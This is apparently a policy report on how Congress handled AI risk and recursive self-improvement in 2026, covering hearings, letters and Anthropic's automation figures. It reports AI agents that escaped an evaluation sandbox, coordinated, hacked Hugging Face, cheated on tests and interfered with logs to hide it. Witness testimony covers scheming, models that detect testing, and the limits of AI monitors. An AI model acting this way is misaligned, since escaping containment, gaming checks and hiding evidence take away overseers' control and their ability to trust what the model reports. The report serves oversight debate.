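The panelists agreed on less than the coverage implied. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that all four thought the best-known warnings, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not overstated. But Sanders put that question to only three of them. He asked the fourth, Xue, whether countries were working together well enough, and Xue answered that their efforts were fragmented. Zeng thought a provably safe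 AI might be scientifically impossible, but he disagreed with Krueger that a superintelligence would probably displace people. Zeng hoped a superintelligence could be altruistic if people first learned to treat other species better.

Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and a *Washington Post* editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists could sit down with each other. Responsible Statecraft described him at the time as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the danger.

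### The letters of May and June

Two weeks later, 35 House members, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the letter with 32 names. The full text from the Office of Rep. Bob Latta (2026), the Ohio Republican who led the effort, is dated May 13 and mostly concerns software flaws. The members asked how the government would receive and check large numbers of vulnerabilities found by AI and get them fixed.

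They went further in their sixth request, asking for a process to detect sudden jumps in what frontier models can do. The capabilities they wanted watched were hacking, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and AI research and development, "including successor model development". They reasoned that Mythos was good at hacking because models in general had become better at coding, reasoning and using tools, so the next jump might come in another field.

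The members gave two security reasons for watching AI research in particular. A model that can help build its successor is more worth stealing, which makes it more urgent to protect its weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone with a copy could use to run the model). Such a model could also shorten the time that government and industry have to respond. The letter did not mention the possibility that the successor might escape control, although two of its signers, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Nathaniel Moran, had asked about such risks in 2025. The members wanted a staff briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45.

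Banks sent his own letter the same day, to Bessent, Cairncross and three other officials, and he was much more direct about self-improvement. *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) begins with a brief mention of Mythos. Banks then described AI that outperforms humans at making AI breakthroughs as perhaps the most meaningful threshold anyone had identified, because it could lead to rapid, self-reinforcing improvement. "America must reach this threshold before the PRC [People's Republic of China]," he wrote. In the next paragraph he said it was unresolved whether people could keep powerful AI systems under control, and that companies pursuing superintelligence thought it might bring risks science could not yet address.

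Banks called this a "dual mandate" and acknowledged that it made policy hard. Moran had run into the same difficulty at the June 2025 hearing, and Banks's letter doesn't resolve it. If nobody knows how to control a self-improving system, the country that builds one first will be the first to face that problem. But Banks did ask questions that few Republicans were asking, including when the government should *require* companies to report incidents and what it could do if a company backed out of a voluntary agreement. He also proposed that talks with China cover only policies the United States would adopt even if China cheated.

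In early June Trump signed his order on testing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, and Banks wrote to the administration again. Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported that Banks supported the order but wanted any voluntary federal testing to take account of AI that could improve itself without human intervention. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the order by proposing mandatory outside testing and a power to block risky releases. According to a summary in Tech Policy Press (2026), he listed autonomous self-improvement separately from cyberattacks and loss of control.

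### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it that week, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that its models were responsible, as Fortune (2026) reported. The models had escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. Later reports showed that hundreds of agents had coordinated with one another. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organizations, and Meta also reported an incident.

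Members of Congress first responded by asking OpenAI what had gone wrong. On July 31, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing, troubled that the models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in real time. The same day, the consumer group Public Citizen urged Congress to open an investigation. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI asking for its logs. When the company replied on August 31, Casar called the answer insufficient and said it revealed "improper sandboxing" (a sandbox is an isolated environment for running untrusted software) and other flawed security practices.

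In August, five Senate Democrats (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) complained that the administration had been too passive about the breach, CyberScoop reported. They also thought the administration had overstepped in June, when the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Their main fear, according to the letter published by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), was that unpredictable rules would drive companies and governments towards Chinese models.

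Banks drew a different lesson, that the government should oversee AI models before their release. On August 5 he wrote to Bessent that both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents had involved models that the public could not use. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) argues that the government can rely on tests before release for most products, but that an AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Banks called this gap in the rules the "undisclosed-models loophole", a phrase from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He asked how an oversight body modeled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, might close it. He also asked when companies expected AI to speed up AI research substantially, and how the government could prepare for research agents that are used only inside companies.

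### "Pacing the Frontier"

By early August, staff at the leading AI companies had published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI could start to advance so quickly that people would no longer understand or control the systems being built. That is essentially what people fear from recursive self-improvement, so the statement was closer to the subject than Mythos or the breach. The staff wanted the international community to create a way to pause.

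Sanders quoted the warning in an August 10 letter to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Sanders (2026) began with reports that researchers had used AI to create new viruses, then turned to the Hugging Face breach and cited Yoshua Bengio's view that the incidents should be a wake-up call. "I agree," he wrote. "So do the top scientists at the companies you lead." He then quoted the staff statement, which warned about where AI development was heading, to support his point about incidents that had already happened.

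He asked all three men to pause AI development, reminding them that their companies had each promised to stop or delay work if a model became too dangerous. He argued that this point had been reached, citing the CIA director's remark that AI models were "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He said he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did nothing. By September he and Casar were preparing a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

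### The week of September 8

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He gave up his equity when he left on September 8. In a post on X, he said that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several Anthropic employees backed him publicly. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted one of them, Evan Hubinger, as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years.

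A policy adviser told the *Wall Street Journal* that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before (the article also appeared in Hindustan Times as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*). Bengio and Stuart Russell had testified in 2023, and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, in 2024. But all three spoke to the same Senate subcommittee, while Coxon's post went viral.

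On Wednesday, September 9, several members made proposals on AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI and the country's future. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted urgent talks with China on safety guardrails and testing before the two governments met later that month, a position close to the one Sanders had held almost alone in April. Ro Khanna of California asked for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, and for "kill switches" to shut down dangerous systems. Sanders invited senators to a private briefing. Ted Cruz, who had asked about Skynet in 2016, said "This is scary stuff" on a daytime talk show.

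Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, used Coxon's warning to support an investigation. That week he told Altman that the subcommittee would look into the Hugging Face breach. In the letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) obtained, he wrote that more experts were warning about "the existential risks of AI" and cited three Anthropic researchers. He asked 16 questions, with answers due by October 1, according to TechSpot. Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman separately on September 9 and did not rely on the extinction warning. He was alarmed by new evidence that the agents had evaded monitoring on a larger scale than OpenAI first disclosed, and by reports that the company had restricted independent auditors and made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit.

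Some members doubted Coxon. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, asked on social media whether he had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. An unnamed Democrat, the ranking member of a committee, told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

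Even if someone had organized the September warnings, that would explain only part of the year's concern. Banks and the 35 House members wrote their letters in the spring, and the breach did not depend on anyone's opinion. Some of the September proposals also predated Coxon's resignation. Ted Lieu of California and Bill Foster of Illinois, both Democrats, had met Hakeem Jeffries, their party's leader in the House, the week before Coxon quit to discuss a select committee on AI. A few dozen members were already working on the subject, and Coxon probably made many more feel they had to answer for it, eight weeks before an election.

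In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday, September 12, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen across the industry" and urged companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. On Sunday Mike Johnson, the House speaker, argued against any emergency session.

Congress returned on Monday, and Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* quoted him as saying that "warning bells are ringing louder than they ever have". The remarks it quoted did not name Amodei. Schumer listed the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Senators could ask about self-improvement as part of the discussion of testing, but Schumer didn't list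 it separately, even though the head of a leading company had said two days earlier that it was under way.

### Security, control and self-improvement

Nothing in the letters about the breach suggests that OpenAI's agents were trying to improve themselves or build a successor. Banks said a model had chosen, without human direction, to break into Hugging Face as the most effective way to achieve the objective of its test. The incident was a security failure for both companies and a small loss of control for OpenAI, but it is not evidence of how fast AI research could speed up.

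The intrusion at Hugging Face is indirectly relevant to the worry, raised by Clymer and colleagues, that people will lose track of what research agents are doing. OpenAI did not realize that its own agent was responsible until several days after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. A company that misses its agent's attack on an outside firm could also miss a research agent departing from its instructions, when there would be no victim to report it.

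Banks made that connection but kept the two problems separate, asking one set of questions about containment and theft and another about AI research. The 35 House members also listed AI research as a separate capability. Casar kept the subjects apart by writing to OpenAI about sandboxing and logs while he prepared a ban on superintelligence with Sanders. Hawley and Sanders combined the two. Hawley cited Anthropic staff's fears of extinction as a reason to examine a security breach at OpenAI, but full answers to his 16 questions about the breach might not address those fears.

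The confusion affects what members ask for. Lieu defended his kill-switch bill to CNN by saying that people must be able to turn off systems or agents "that go rogue". Such a switch would help with a runaway agent if the company noticed in time. It would do much less about the race that Coxon described, in which the systems may be doing what their developers want and the developers don't want to turn them off.

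## What do legislators ask the experts?

Legislators mostly ask about security, China and who should pay when an AI system does damage. The fullest public record of their questions comes from a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026. Three of the five witnesses described AI that deceives its makers or takes over their research, while the senators asked mainly about harm that AI agents were already doing. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, probably came closest to asking about recursive self-improvement when he asked whether people could still follow how these systems reason.

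### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Josh Hawley called the hearing three weeks after he told Sam Altman that his subcommittee would look into the Hugging Face breach. The subcommittee covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so it is an odd choice for the subject. The hearing's official page, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), gives the full title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", which suggests a focus on cyberattacks more than superintelligence.

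Hawley invited Altman, who declined. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in the preceding weeks. Those meetings were private, but at the hearing Altman would have had to answer questions in public and under oath.

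Chris Painter gave the most detailed account of the breach. He is president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models and had investigated the incident. According to his figures, reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents also found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of a much more ambitious goal.

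Painter argued more broadly that AI agents are hard to supervise. They can now finish tasks that would take human experts days, and they work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't check them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Painter wanted the government and the companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well the safeguards work and when agents misbehave.

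Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a group that looks for what he calls "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing other goals. He told the senators that researchers already see it, and that models are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. His main proposal was "embedded evaluations". LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* explains that qualified outside researchers would get the same access as employees and test models throughout development. They could also see models that a company never releases, which would address a gap that worried Senator Jim Banks in August. Hobbhahn also wanted companies to keep models' reasoning readable by people. He thought AI research could be fully automated within two years.

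### Kokotajlo's case

Daniel Kokotajlo centered his testimony on automated research. He worked on forecasts at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024, and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. His opening statement, printed in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to superintelligence by automating their own research. He said AI already writes almost all of their code, and guessed there was an even chance of automating the rest by the end of 2028.

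He said automated research would involve swarms hundreds of times larger than the Hugging Face attackers, whom he put at about a thousand. That would be hundreds of thousands of agents. People now act like managers of AI employees, he said, but they would become more like the board of directors of an all-AI company and would rely on AI-written explanations to know what was happening. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam was describing his own habits, and other engineers may be more careful. But if the habit is common, people could easily meet a legal requirement of human approval by signing off on work they hadn't read.

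Kokotajlo then explained why it may get harder to notice that an AI is pursuing goals other than the ones people gave it. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test will soon be very weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Their written reasoning (the chain of thought) is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. They are also getting better at hacking, which could help them falsify the evidence. He added that the agents behind the breach had apparently received some alignment training (training to follow their makers' intentions) and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. If so, those scores were a poor predictor of what the agents would do.

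The first of his two recommendations was much more transparency. He said METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on the company's premises. LaCasse reports that he wanted companies to disclose their incident logs, how much computing power they devote to alignment and control research, and data that would help outsiders measure and predict self-improvement.

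The second was to move computing power away from automating AI research. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested a share of, for example, 10 percent. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a fivefold cut would reduce both the number of AI researchers and the experiments they could run. In the simple model of self-improvement, where AI supplies all the research labor, one fifth of the labor makes each doubling of software quality take five times as long, so a 12-month doubling would take five years. The cut does not change *r*, the returns to research, so a loop that was going to speed up would still speed up, only more slowly. The cut would give people more time to study control, but it would not remove the danger.

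Kokotajlo also said that if companies were pacing themselves, the trend of progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI should bend downwards. Outsiders would need the companies' data to check this, so the test depends on his first recommendation.

Besides warning about loss of control, he told the senators that the superintelligence race could concentrate power in one place, raise the risk of world war, and lead to bioterrorism and large economic problems, according to a Turkish news report, *ABD Senatosunda uzmanlar, süper zeka yarışının tehlikelerine karşı uyardı*.

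The other two witnesses discussed more familiar problems. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, said AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, though not necessarily inventing new kinds of attack. He described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system steered the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, talked about liability, a subject Hawley returned to repeatedly.

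### Sanders's closed briefing

Bernie Sanders had planned a private, hour-long briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, two weeks earlier. Axios broke the news on September 9. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

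There seems to be no public account of which senators came, how many there were or what they asked. The briefing shows that Sanders wanted his colleagues to hear these warnings, but it is unclear how many were interested. He would have had good reason to hold it in private, since senators may be more willing to ask basic questions without cameras. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said something similar about his own committee's closed AI roundtables. In a committee release carried by EIN Presswire, he called them "amazing" and praised the participation of members from both sides. Members have probably learned more than public hearings show.

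### Six kinds of question

The questions that members put to witnesses, companies and the public in 2025 and 2026 fall into six kinds.

| Question | Named example | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Can companies see what their systems are doing? | Ruben Gallego, September 30 | Control, now and during self-improvement |
| Who can order a stop? | Hawley's September letter to OpenAI | Agents already misbehaving |
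| Who would know first? | Andy Kim, September 30 | Incidents that nobody reports |
| What if China continues? | Joni Ernst, September 30 | The pace of AI development |
| What happens to jobs? | Bernie Sanders, December 2025 | Economic harm |
| Who is liable? | Hawley, September 30 | Damage by AI agents |

Only the questions about visibility and China bear directly on recursive self-improvement. Witnesses at the September hearing discussed automated AI research, but none of the press accounts attributes a question about it to a particular senator. Nathaniel Moran's exchange about red lines at the June 2025 House hearing is still the clearest example of a member asking about AI that builds its successors.

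Gallego asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, meaning that it had already happened. The previous year, researchers studying an OpenAI model had seen reasoning that was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand. He had no reliable technical solution. Developers could train other models to translate, but he thought this would be "a very brittle solution". (A company that did this would have to trust one AI's account of what another was thinking.) This matters for self-improvement because people who can't follow a model's reasoning will struggle to judge the successor it designs.

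In his letter to Altman, Hawley raised the question of who can order a stop. According to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, he complained that OpenAI had learned its agents were behaving in a "rogue" way and let them continue for weeks. If he is right, the company had a way to stop them but was unwilling to use it, or didn't understand what it was seeing. A law that only required developers to keep a shutdown mechanism would not have solved that.

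At the hearing, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, raised the same problem from the government's side. The day before, Trump and six technology executives had signed an accord that the president called "morally binding". Blumenthal pointed out that the companies could choose to stop honoring it. No federal agency has clear authority to halt the training of a model, though the Commerce Department showed in June that it could restrict who uses a finished one.

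Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and the subcommittee's ranking member, worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents had occurred, because companies may never report many of them. His concern was reasonable, since Stan wrote that six research groups had just found that OpenAI's agents had passed messages through at least ten other sites that the company had not disclosed. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had already asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the safety of OpenAI's models, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about incident reporting. But a sudden acceleration in a company's own research is not an incident in the usual sense, and a reporting rule written for hacking would probably not cover it.

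### What if China continues?

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because the United States could lose its lead if it slowed down and China did not. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said repeatedly at the hearing that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life.

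Gallego doubted that Beijing, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. He has a point, but it answers only part of Ernst's worry, because Beijing could keep agents away from the Chinese public and still let its laboratories automate their research as fast as they liked. It would have been more useful to ask the witnesses whether Chinese companies could keep up if American ones slowed down. Kokotajlo thought that limits on American research could also slow China's advances. This is plausible if Chinese developers learn from American models, but it would be hard to say by how much.

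People who agree that AI needs curbs also disagree about China. On September 15, Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, both spoke at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington organized by Tegmark's institute. KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported that Sanders hoped Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to end exchanges of chips and knowledge with China and send home Chinese nationals working in American laboratories. A treaty would need inspections and technical contact between the two countries, which Bannon's plan would make much harder.

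### Jobs and liability

Speaking on CNN in December 2025 about technology billionaires who were spending heavily on AI, Sanders asked, "What are they gonna do when people have no jobs?" Bowden, in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, set the remark beside a Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that AI could replace or make obsolete more than 11 percent of jobs in the United States. Jobs also came up at the June 2025 House hearing, but the press accounts of September 30 do not mention them.

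Congress more often deals with economic harm in other committees. In June 2026, the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI and the "American Dream", at which its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, raised economic risks and sales of advanced chips to China, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). One of the witnesses was Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) describes her testimony as about risks to the economy and the public "whether or not there is an AI bubble". Her argument does not depend on AI becoming superhuman, so a senator who doubts that forecast can still accept it.

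On September 30, Hawley himself raised liability, comparing AI to any other product: "if you break it, you pay for it." Ohm told him that some law already applies. Victims can sue in state courts for negligence or over a faulty product, and federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices may also help. Criminal law is harder to use because hacking statutes often require proof of intent, which is difficult to apply to an autonomous system. Ohm recommended strict liability when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. He also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that people could sue developers over attacks by their agents.

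Hawley's slogan, "If you break it, you pay for it," describes strict liability, which goes further than the bill he was planning. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wanted to make companies liable for agents they had designed recklessly. Recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, and it is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, so a company could cause harm without having to pay for it.

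The courts may settle some of this first. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Liability could make companies more careful with agents that escape, as Hawley predicted. It is less suited to self-improvement, since a company may run an automated research program for months without harming anyone outside it, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that Kokotajlo fears. Hawley also rejected the antitrust exemption that AI companies have sought. Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so without an exemption they might have to slow down separately or wait for the government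 to require it.

### How many members are engaged?

Nobody seems to have published a count by party and chamber. In September, a *Wall Street Journal* article that appeared in Hindustan Times described "dozens of lawmakers" in both parties with new proposals on AI models, which would include some interested only in cybersecurity.

By a rough count from hearings, letters and press coverage, about a tenth of the House has addressed superintelligence, self-improving AI or loss of control. Thirty-five members, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, signed the May 2026 letter asking the government to watch for AI that helps build its successors. About a dozen others, roughly half from each party, have raised at least one of these subjects since 2025. About a dozen senators have spoken on some part of the subject, but far fewer have discussed self-improvement itself. Banks has done so most directly.

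These figures could be too low because they miss what members said in their home states and districts or in private. They could also be too high because, for example, some signers of the May letter may have cared only about its requests on software flaws. The partisan balance is fairly even and is probably more reliable than the totals.

Quotations from the most worried members make Congress sound more united and more frightened than it is. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) reproduces an AP article on the House roundtable of April 16. The article's headline includes "fears of 'destruction'", echoing Eli Crane's question about whether the AI race might destroy humanity. At the same session, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive government data into chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina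 Republican, asked whether it should be illegal for AI to use someone's likeness to make pornography. These concerns are serious but have little to do with superintelligence.

Hawley's September letter cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. At the hearing three weeks later, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and expressed impatience with "all of this talk about the end of the world". He seems mainly angry at companies that call their own products dangerous and then ask not to be held responsible. The hearing's starkest quotation in the summary of The New York Sun's *‘We Are So Far Behind’* is about agents that exist now. A senator said the country's inability to protect itself against rogue agents "should scare the shit outta people".

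After watching a demonstration in which Anthropic's Mythos model broke into a bank's systems and emptied accounts, Garbarino concluded that the government needed access to such models for defense. "I don't think we should slow down," he said, though he wanted testing and guardrails. By December, members still had no clear consensus on which core ideas should go into a law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That week, Sanders told the Senate that AI development should be considered a national emergency, and the Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive over fears that powerful chips could reach Beijing.

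### Who gets invited

Members' choice of witnesses influences which questions seem sensible. On September 30, according to LaCasse, the panel mostly agreed that frontier AI would outgrow its developers' ability to control it. None of the eight people on the programs of the September briefing and hearing is known for arguing that the self-improvement loop would stall because research gets harder or chips run short. Senators therefore had no one to challenge Kokotajlo with that argument, though his forecast partly depends on its being wrong. Tegmark spoke at Sanders's panel in April and was on the program again in September.

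Skeptics testify too, but usually at other events. Nicol Turner Lee called the singularity hypothetical at a House hearing in September 2025, and Robert Atkinson told the April roundtable that he didn't think AI would kill everyone. Cybersecurity hearings tend to have a different set of witnesses. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists those for June 4, including Sandra Joyce of Google, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and Matthew Guariglia, a civil-liberties analyst. Congress has heard most of the relevant views, but people who disagree have seldom appeared together to respond to one another.

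The same House subcommittee has scheduled its next hearing on frontier AI for December 10. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists as witnesses two cybersecurity executives, the director of a coalition that works on the security of industrial systems, and a fellow from the AI Now Institute. One of the executives, Rob Lee, heads Dragos, which sent Gaudette to the Senate in September. None of the witnesses comes from an AI developer or a group that tests frontier models.

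## Is AI already improving itself?

AI is improving itself only in a limited sense. At the leading companies, AI now does much of the work of building AI, but people still choose the goals, and the best available estimate is that the gains are too small to keep accelerating on their own. Part of the confusion comes from differing definitions. When Dario Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, he was apparently describing AI that speeds up the people who build the next model. *When AI builds itself*, written in June by two of his colleagues at Anthropic, says "We are not there yet," but it is referring to self-improvement without human help.

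Nearly all the measurements come from the companies themselves. This is a problem because a company may benefit from reporting high figures to impress investors or low ones to stay below its own safety thresholds.

### Lines of code

Anthropic traced over 80 percent of the lines of code that its staff merged into its production codebase in May 2026 to its model Claude. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding tool, Claude Code. The true share is probably higher, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that ordinary software generates. Executives who say 90 percent or more also count scripts and experimental code.

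Outsiders can't check the count, and they have doubted earlier ones. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. When articles that autumn suggested this had come true at Anthropic, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling advanced AI, disputed the claim. By January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70 to 90 percent, according to Fortune (2026). The same article cites a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29 percent of the American Python functions it examined on the code-sharing site GitHub. The 80 percent figure therefore may not describe the software industry as a whole.

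The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, partly because the nonprofit METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

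Experts disagree widely about how much a fourfold productivity gain would speed up overall progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that a fivefold speedup of research labor would be enough. By Redwood's estimate, a true fourfold gain would bring Anthropic close to doubling its pace, while by Anthropic's own estimate the company is still very far from doing so.

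The system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. Tom Davidson's early warning sign for a pause was a doubling. However, the system card would still be accurate if AI were making progress 50 percent faster.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September Anthropic also published an index of how far it has automated its own research. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff do these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation.

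The ratings use a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. At level 3, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI finds the problem and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

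Level 4 fairly describes directed automation, so this is the clearest sign so far that a company has moved beyond using AI as an assistant. But the index measures how much work Claude leads, not how important that work is or how much faster it goes. If the 26 percent were mostly easy tasks, the next model might arrive no sooner. A scale with only a few levels can also make steady improvement look sudden, because a task just short of level 4 in February was not counted. The list of tasks was also drawn from July's work and may not suit February's well.

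The biggest weakness of these figures is that Claude graded its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. Outsiders may soon be able to check the figures, since Anthropic plans to take in embedded evaluators, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

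Anthropic's figures also bear on senators' September questions about supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor, which checks every action before it happens, blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. These low numbers could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss things. In one week in July, safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development.

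### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, so the result doesn't mean that real training would run 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful, and it shows very rapid progress on a task with a fixed goal, though writing code to someone else's specification is only part of research.

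AI's ability to choose the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for a better step. A separate Claude acting as judge, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude may be good at correcting a researcher's poor choices, but it is far from able to replace a researcher who chooses well.

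Anthropic has based safety decisions on weaker evidence than this. Its February risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. The model had already maxed out most of the autonomy tests, so this conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

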